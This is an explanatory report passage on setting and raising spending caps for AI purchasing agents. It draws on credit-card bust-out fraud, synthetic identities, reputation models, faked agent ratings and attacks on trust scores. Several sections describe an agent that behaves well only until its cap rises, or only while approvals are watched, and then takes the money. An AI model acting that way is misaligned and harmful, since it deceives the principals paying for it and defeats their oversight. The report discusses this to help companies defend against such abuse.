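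An automatic rule for raising an agent's cap closely resembles evergreen consent, because the principal agrees once and every later increase follows without another decision. Asking each time lets the principal refuse, but this helps only if she realises that a higher cap may itself raise spending. A finance director who believes that unused headroom costs nothing is in the same position as the borrower who expects to control himself. If department heads can choose higher caps for their agents, the Canadian results suggest that those who expect to overspend may be the most eager to do so.

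### Lenders, sellers and principals

A bank earns interest when a higher limit leads to more debt, so the loop is often profitable as long as the customer keeps paying. The purchasing agent's principal pays for everything the agent buys, so she has no reason to want more spending for its own sake. She can set a high trigger for increases, lower the cap after a quiet month, or ask what the last increase achieved.

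Companies that sell computing are much more like the bank. They earn more when a customer's agents use more, and OpenAI's monthly limits rise with what the customer has already bought. A customer with a record of paying is also a safer one, so this doesn't show that sellers set their tiers to encourage waste. But a principal who uses the seller's limit as her own cap is relying on a figure chosen by a company that profits when she spends more.

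Unlike agents, cardholders must repay what they borrow, often with interest, and they still spent part of each extra dollar. Agents therefore have one less reason for restraint. But a cardholder enjoys what the money buys, and an agent may not care about having more toner, so it is unclear whether agents would respond more or less strongly than people. The 30% figure also can't be applied directly to agents, because it describes a balance of debt and an agent's cap usually limits monthly spending.

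The kind of work probably matters more than either difference. An agent that restocks a supply cupboard runs out of things to buy, but a research or programming agent can nearly always run one more check. The people who assign the tasks may also respond to a higher cap. A team that learns its agent's cap has doubled may give it jobs that previously went undone. Evidence about human spending applies more directly to this response.

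Unlike a bank, a principal can also raise the cap without telling the agent, and an agent that doesn't know about the increase can't plan to use it. But hiding the budget completely would be a mistake, because Li and colleagues' agents hit their cap less often when they could see how many tokens remained. The company could tell the agent how much it may use on the current task without disclosing the monthly cap.

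The company could also copy Aydin's experiment. If 50 purchasing agents are due for an increase from $1,000 to $2,000 a month, it could raise the cap for 25 chosen at random and make the others wait. If monthly spending varies by about $200 from agent to agent, one month of data would be enough to detect an average rise of about $160 with 80% probability. The test would detect a response of 30 cents per extra dollar of cap, or $300 a month, but could easily miss one of 11 cents, or $110. The company would then have to check what the extra money bought, because the added spending could pay for useful work that the old cap had held back.

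## Does good conduct under a low cap predict conduct under a high one?

A company that raises its agent's cap after six months without misconduct assumes that good conduct under a low cap predicts good conduct under a high one. "Low-and-grow" lenders assume the same when they start borrowers on small credit limits and raise them after on-time payments. This assumption can fail, as it does in bust-out fraud, where a borrower pays on time to get a higher limit, then uses all the credit and doesn't repay it.

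### Four good years, then two weeks

Many criminals who plan a bust-out use a synthetic identity, an invented person put together from real and made-up details. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) breaks the scheme into five steps:

1. The fraudster invents a person, often using the Social Security number of a child, who won't check their credit for years.
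2. She applies for credit in that name. The lender usually refuses, but its inquiry makes the credit bureau open a file, which then serves as evidence that the person exists.
3. She keeps applying until a lender says yes.
4. She repays on time for months or years to get higher limits and more accounts. Some fraudsters speed this up by paying a stranger with good credit to add the invented person to an account.
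5. She spends up to every limit and stops paying.

In an illustration from the Federal Reserve's *Use Case*, a woman opens seven cards, most with limits of about $5,000. For four years she pays promptly and uses the cards lightly, so her record looks like that of an excellent customer, and most of the limits rise to around $35,000. She then uses up all the limits within two weeks. She pays off each card with an online check and spends the restored credit before the check bounces, which lets her take about $70,000 from an account with a $35,000 limit. Slow metering similarly lets an agent use more than its cap.

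Criminals have done this on a large scale. In 2013, US prosecutors charged 18 people over a ring that had used more than 7,000 invented identities to get more than 25,000 credit cards. The ring made small purchases and regular payments to raise its credit limits, and stole at least $200 million, or roughly $8,000 per card.

Estimates of the total losses vary widely. The consultancy Auriemma put US lenders' losses from synthetic identities at $6 billion in 2016, up to 20% of all their credit losses. The anti-fraud company FiVerity estimated more than $35 billion for 2023, according to the Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025). TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) uses a narrower measure, the credit available to synthetic identities on four types of US loan, which fell from $3.1 billion at the end of 2024 to $2.6 billion at the end of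 2025. TransUnion thinks criminals may be moving to less prepared industries, however. None of these figures separates bust-outs from other uses of synthetic identities.

Building a record used to take a lot of work, but the Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* warns that criminals can now use AI to make routine transactions at many banks at once, which makes their fake accounts look established.

### Starting small

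Economists have modeled the same problem. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), someone must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can show that the person is reliable, so even an enemy has a reason to behave well at first. Sobel works out when it is better to build a reputation and when it is better to exploit it.

Starting with low stakes limits what a bad partner can take. In Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, two partners who are unsure of each other's intentions decide how much to put at stake over time. In the best arrangements, they generally start small and raise the stakes. Good and bad partners can be told apart quickly, and two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. This is probably the best theoretical support for tying caps to an agent's record. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), Watson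 found that telling partners apart takes longer under a strong renegotiation condition, so the result depends on what the partners can commit to.

A bad partner gives itself away early only if waiting isn't worthwhile. Take a fraudster that gains nothing from honest work and values a dollar next month at $\delta$ of a dollar today. If the cap will rise from $c$ to $c'$ in $k$ months, the fraudster does better to wait when

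$$\delta^k c' > c$$

Suppose the company doubles the purchasing agent's cap from $1,000 to $2,000 after six clean months. With $\delta = 0.99$, $2,000 in six months is worth about $1,883 today, more than the $1,000 available now, so the fraudster behaves well until the cap rises. It would strike at once only if it discounted the future by more than about 11% a month. The company could remove the reason to wait by raising the cap no more than 1% a month, but the cap would then take almost six years to double. Larger steps make waiting more attractive, and the fortyfold last step in Sharif's payment draft is an extreme case. Based on an experiment with people, *Starting Small* similarly recommends raising the stakes in a second round, but not by too much.

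New agents need close supervision for another reason. *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* explains that a reputation can take time to start influencing a borrower's behavior, so borrowers with short records are the most likely to need restrictive terms and extra monitoring. A company should therefore watch an agent closely when it starts work, and again after each large increase in its cap, because a patient fraudster would wait until then to cheat.

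### When abuse pays

Let the agent's side, meaning the agent or whoever controls it, earn $v$ a month from honest use. If it abuses its limit $L$, it takes $L$ once and never works for the principal again. It has already earned this month's $v$, so it gives up only the later months:

$$\delta v + \delta^2 v + \delta^3 v + \dots = \frac{\delta v}{1-\delta}$$

Abuse therefore pays when

$$L > \frac{\delta v}{1-\delta}$$

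Suppose an outside vendor runs the purchasing agent, the company's true need has grown to $1,000 a month, and meeting it honestly is worth $100 a month to the vendor. With $\delta = 0.99$, a vendor that abuses the limit gives up future earnings worth $0.99 \times 100 / 0.01 = \$9{,}900$, so abuse pays once the limit passes $9,900.

This condition doesn't depend on the number of clean months, so a vendor with five clean years faces the same temptation as one with six clean months if both expect the same future business. The vendor's honest earnings depend on how much the company needs, so setting the limit above that need only adds to the temptation. Even a trusted agent's cap should therefore stay close to what the agent needs.

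A cap of $1,000 may seem overcautious when the threshold is $9,900, but the threshold is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Abuse pays above |
|---|---|
| No change | $9,900 |
| $\delta$ is 0.95 | $1,900 |
| $\delta$ is 0.90 | $900 |
| The contract ends in 12 months | $1,125 |
| The contract ends in 6 months | $579 |
| Nobody notices for three months, so the vendor takes the limit three times | $3,333 |

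The company knows when the contract ends, so it can lower the cap or check more orders as that date approaches, even though it can't observe $\delta$ and may not know what the contract is worth to the vendor.

### Coming back under a new name

A vendor that can return under another name gives up much less. If a new identity costs $60 and takes two months to establish, the vendor loses the $60 and two months' earnings, about $257 in total. Abuse is then profitable even under a $1,000 cap, and the vendor can repeat it. According to TransUnion, some credit card criminals instead reuse an old identity by falsely reporting its unpaid debts as fraud, so that they no longer count against its credit score.

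*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a market in which a good reputation brings an agent more business. At any time, the agent can take part of the value that customers have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. A better reputation gives it more future income to lose, but also more money to take. If it can quickly rebuild its business, the threat of losing its reputation may not keep it honest.

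Gatta and colleagues also consider a deposit that the agent loses if it misbehaves. A $5,000 deposit would raise the threshold in the example from $9,900 to $14,900 if it cost the vendor nothing to provide. But if the vendor has to borrow the money at 1% a month, the interest uses up half of its $100 monthly earnings. The remaining honest work is worth $4,950, so with the deposit the threshold is only $9,950. In the *Tempting the Agent* model, too, a larger deposit can discourage abuse but make honest work more expensive. The company could avoid most of this problem by paying interest on the deposit.

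### Agents that don't value their future

The abuse condition suits a vendor with a business to protect. A language model may place no value on next month's work, which makes $\delta$ zero. The condition then can't identify a safe cap, because dishonesty is the better choice at any limit if the model has a use for the money, and no limit would tempt it otherwise.

Someone who hijacks a trusted agent doesn't care about its reputation and can use everything its cap allows. A higher cap earned through years of honest work therefore makes the agent a better target.

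### Records after a model update

A company that replaces the model behind an agent usually keeps the agent's instructions and memory. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agent's behavior also stays the same. They gave three models from different families the same persona, which treated rules as non-negotiable, and the same memories of three occasions when the agent had resisted pressure to cut corners. Each agent first explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then made a decision in a workplace scenario, and then received a message challenging that decision.

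In 5,760 runs across 12 regulated fields, switching the agent's model sometimes significantly changed how often the agent complied and sometimes made no measurable difference. Every model's stated intention was to comply, so asking the new model would not have revealed the change. The persona and memories greatly improved compliance in one model but had a negligible effect on the other two.

Like these agents, a new model that takes over an old agent's trust score gets credit for conduct that wasn't its own. The experiment involved following rules rather than spending money, and an update within one model family may change less than a switch between families. However, Kang and colleagues cite research that found substantial changes between successive versions of GPT-3.5 and of GPT-4.

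*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that a change of model should cancel the earlier evidence and trigger a new check. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a more gradual response for a trading agent. When a less-tested model replaces the old one, the agent may still analyze securities and recommend trades but can't place orders. An owner with a different tolerance for risk could instead let it place orders with a person's approval.

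If the company cancels the whole record each time it changes the model, and it does so every four months, the purchasing agent will never complete the six clean months it needs to reach a $2,000 cap. The company could instead rerun a sample of past purchasing decisions, including difficult ones, on the new model and restore the cap sooner if the results are as good. This would catch a less competent model but probably not one that behaves well only while its limit is low.

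A fleet's record can also mislead if the agents are copies of one model, because the copies may share a flaw that none of their past payments triggered. Suppose 50 copies have each made 60 clean payments. If all 3,000 payments were independent, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about one payment in 1,000 would go wrong. A shared flaw would make that estimate unreliable, so the company still needs a fleet ceiling even when the joint record is long.

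### Ratings for less than six cents

A company hiring an outside agent has no record of its own on that agent and may rely on public ratings. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, where anyone can register an agent and rate other people's. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings on three blockchains, from the launch in January 2026 to May 13.

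| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid registration file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid ratings after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) report in *AgentValve* that a single top rating moves the typical rated agent past a trust threshold of 90, so passing it costs only the fee for submitting one rating. Owners can't rate their own agents directly, but they can open another account and do it from there. More than 98% of the ratings include neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. The figures for coordinated reviewers are less certain, because the method flags accounts first funded by the same source, which suggests common control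 but doesn't prove it.

An agent that behaves well only to get a higher cap has to keep that up for a while, but one that buys its ratings need not have done any work. A company can avoid relying on bought ratings by judging an outside agent only on payments the company can verify, starting with its own.

### Credit carried between skills

A genuine record can mislead too, if the agent earned it doing different work. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) examined 14 agents on AppWorld, a set of simulated app tasks, and found that the best agent for phone tasks was not the best for payments. A separate trust score for each skill would reflect this difference. But an agent may have done only a few tasks that use a given skill, so a scoring system may also use evidence from related skills.

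Suppose an agent has done $n_1$ tasks in the skill that matters, with success rate $o_1$, and $n_2$ tasks in a related skill, with success rate $o_2$. If $\beta$ is the weight of the borrowed evidence, the score is

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{n_1 o_1 + \beta n_2 o_2}{n_1 + \beta n_2}$$

If the agent has never used the skill that matters, $n_1$ is zero, $\beta$ and $n_2$ cancel out, and the score is $o_2$. One success at an easy task then gives the agent a perfect score for a valuable skill, however little weight the system gives to borrowed evidence.

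Xia and Wang tested an attacker that had easy-to-obtain evidence in one skill and none in the target skill. They measured the average gap in competence between the agent the system chose and the best agent available, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised the gap from 0 to 0.94.

Refusing to borrow evidence for an agent with no direct record limits the attack but doesn't prevent it. With $\beta = 0.1$, an attacker with 100 easy successes and one failure at the valuable skill still scores $10/11$, or about 0.91.

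Handling larger amounts of money can require a skill that small orders don't test. If the company doubles the purchasing agent's cap after six months of $60 orders, it is relying on those orders to predict how the agent will handle large ones. It could get more direct evidence by letting the agent order up to $2,000 a month but having a person approve any order that takes the month's total above $1,000. The company would then see what the agent tries to buy under the higher limit before risking the full amount. This should reveal poor judgment, but an agent that was behaving well only to earn more trust, and knew about the approvals, would keep behaving well until they stopped.

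### Trust as a limited sum

Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve to limit the damage from fake reputations. It replaces the trust score with the amount of money each participant is willing to risk on another. A buyer can pay a seller only through a chain of participants with enough unused trust between them. The system reserves that trust until the buyer reports on the transaction. A good or neutral report releases it, and a bad one uses it up permanently.

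Suppose honest agents have only two links to a dishonest seller's network, each worth $10. The seller can create thousands of fake identities that trust each other with millions of dollars, but every payment from an honest agent must cross one of the two links, so the honest agents can have at most $20 at risk at any time. Zhang and colleagues tested the system with up to 10,000 fake identities, and the exposure stayed within its limit. Approving a typical payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21.

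Attackers could also pose as buyers and falsely report bad conduct to use up the trust between honest agents. AgentValve makes them pay honest sellers first and limits each chain to $H$ links, so the trust they destroy is at most $H-1$ times what they have paid. With a limit of four links, an attacker that spends $100 can destroy at most $300 of trust.

AgentValve cannot identify which agents deserve trust. If buyers extend more trust to sellers that have served them well, a seller can still behave well until buyers trust it with a larger sum, then take the money. The limit also works less well if a buyer reports success before discovering a fraud, because the system then frees the same trust for another payment.

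A company could use the same idea for its purchasing agent by capping unconfirmed orders at $1,000. Once staff confirmed that an order had arrived and that they needed it, the agent could spend that amount again. It could buy $1,400 of supplies in a busy month without ever having more than $1,000 unconfirmed, and a long record of confirmed orders would not increase what it could spend at once.

### What a record does catch

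Supporters of record-tied caps can reply that most losses may come from agents that are careless or incompetent rather than patient and dishonest. Careless and incompetent agents make mistakes under a low cap too, so a record can identify them, though a trust farmer will still keep a clean one. If a careless agent has a 20% chance of a visible mistake each month, only about 26% of such agents will have a clean record after six months, and about 7% after a year.

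Figures from lending support this reply. Even by Auriemma's estimate, synthetic identities caused at most 20% of credit losses in 2016. Equifax's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Trends in the Automotive Industry* (2026) covers car loans to borrowers in the top credit category. Where Equifax's model found a low risk of a synthetic identity, 0.3% of accounts were at least 90 days behind on payments, compared with 7.9% where it found a high risk. A good record therefore predicts repayment very well when the borrower is probably a real person, and much less well otherwise.

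Fraud can be expensive even when it is rare. Auto Remarketing's *TransUnion* reports that car loans taken out in stolen names were less than half as common in late 2025 as in late 2018, but caused 2.6 times the losses. Some of the largest losses were among borrowers with good credit, who qualify for bigger loans.

For AI agents, the software faults in Khan's catalogue of overruns fit the view that carelessness is more common than abuse. But users would be unlikely to report a dishonest vendor in a public issue tracker, so the catalogue can't show how common abuse is.

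How much a record helps also depends on the size of the cap. Suppose a company has ten careless agents that each waste $500 in one month out of five, and one trust farmer. Together the careless agents waste $12,000 a year. With a $2,000 cap, the trust farmer takes $2,000 once, so using records to screen out most of the careless agents saves far more than the farmer costs. With a $50,000 cap, the farmer takes $50,000 in one month, which is more than the careless agents waste in four years.
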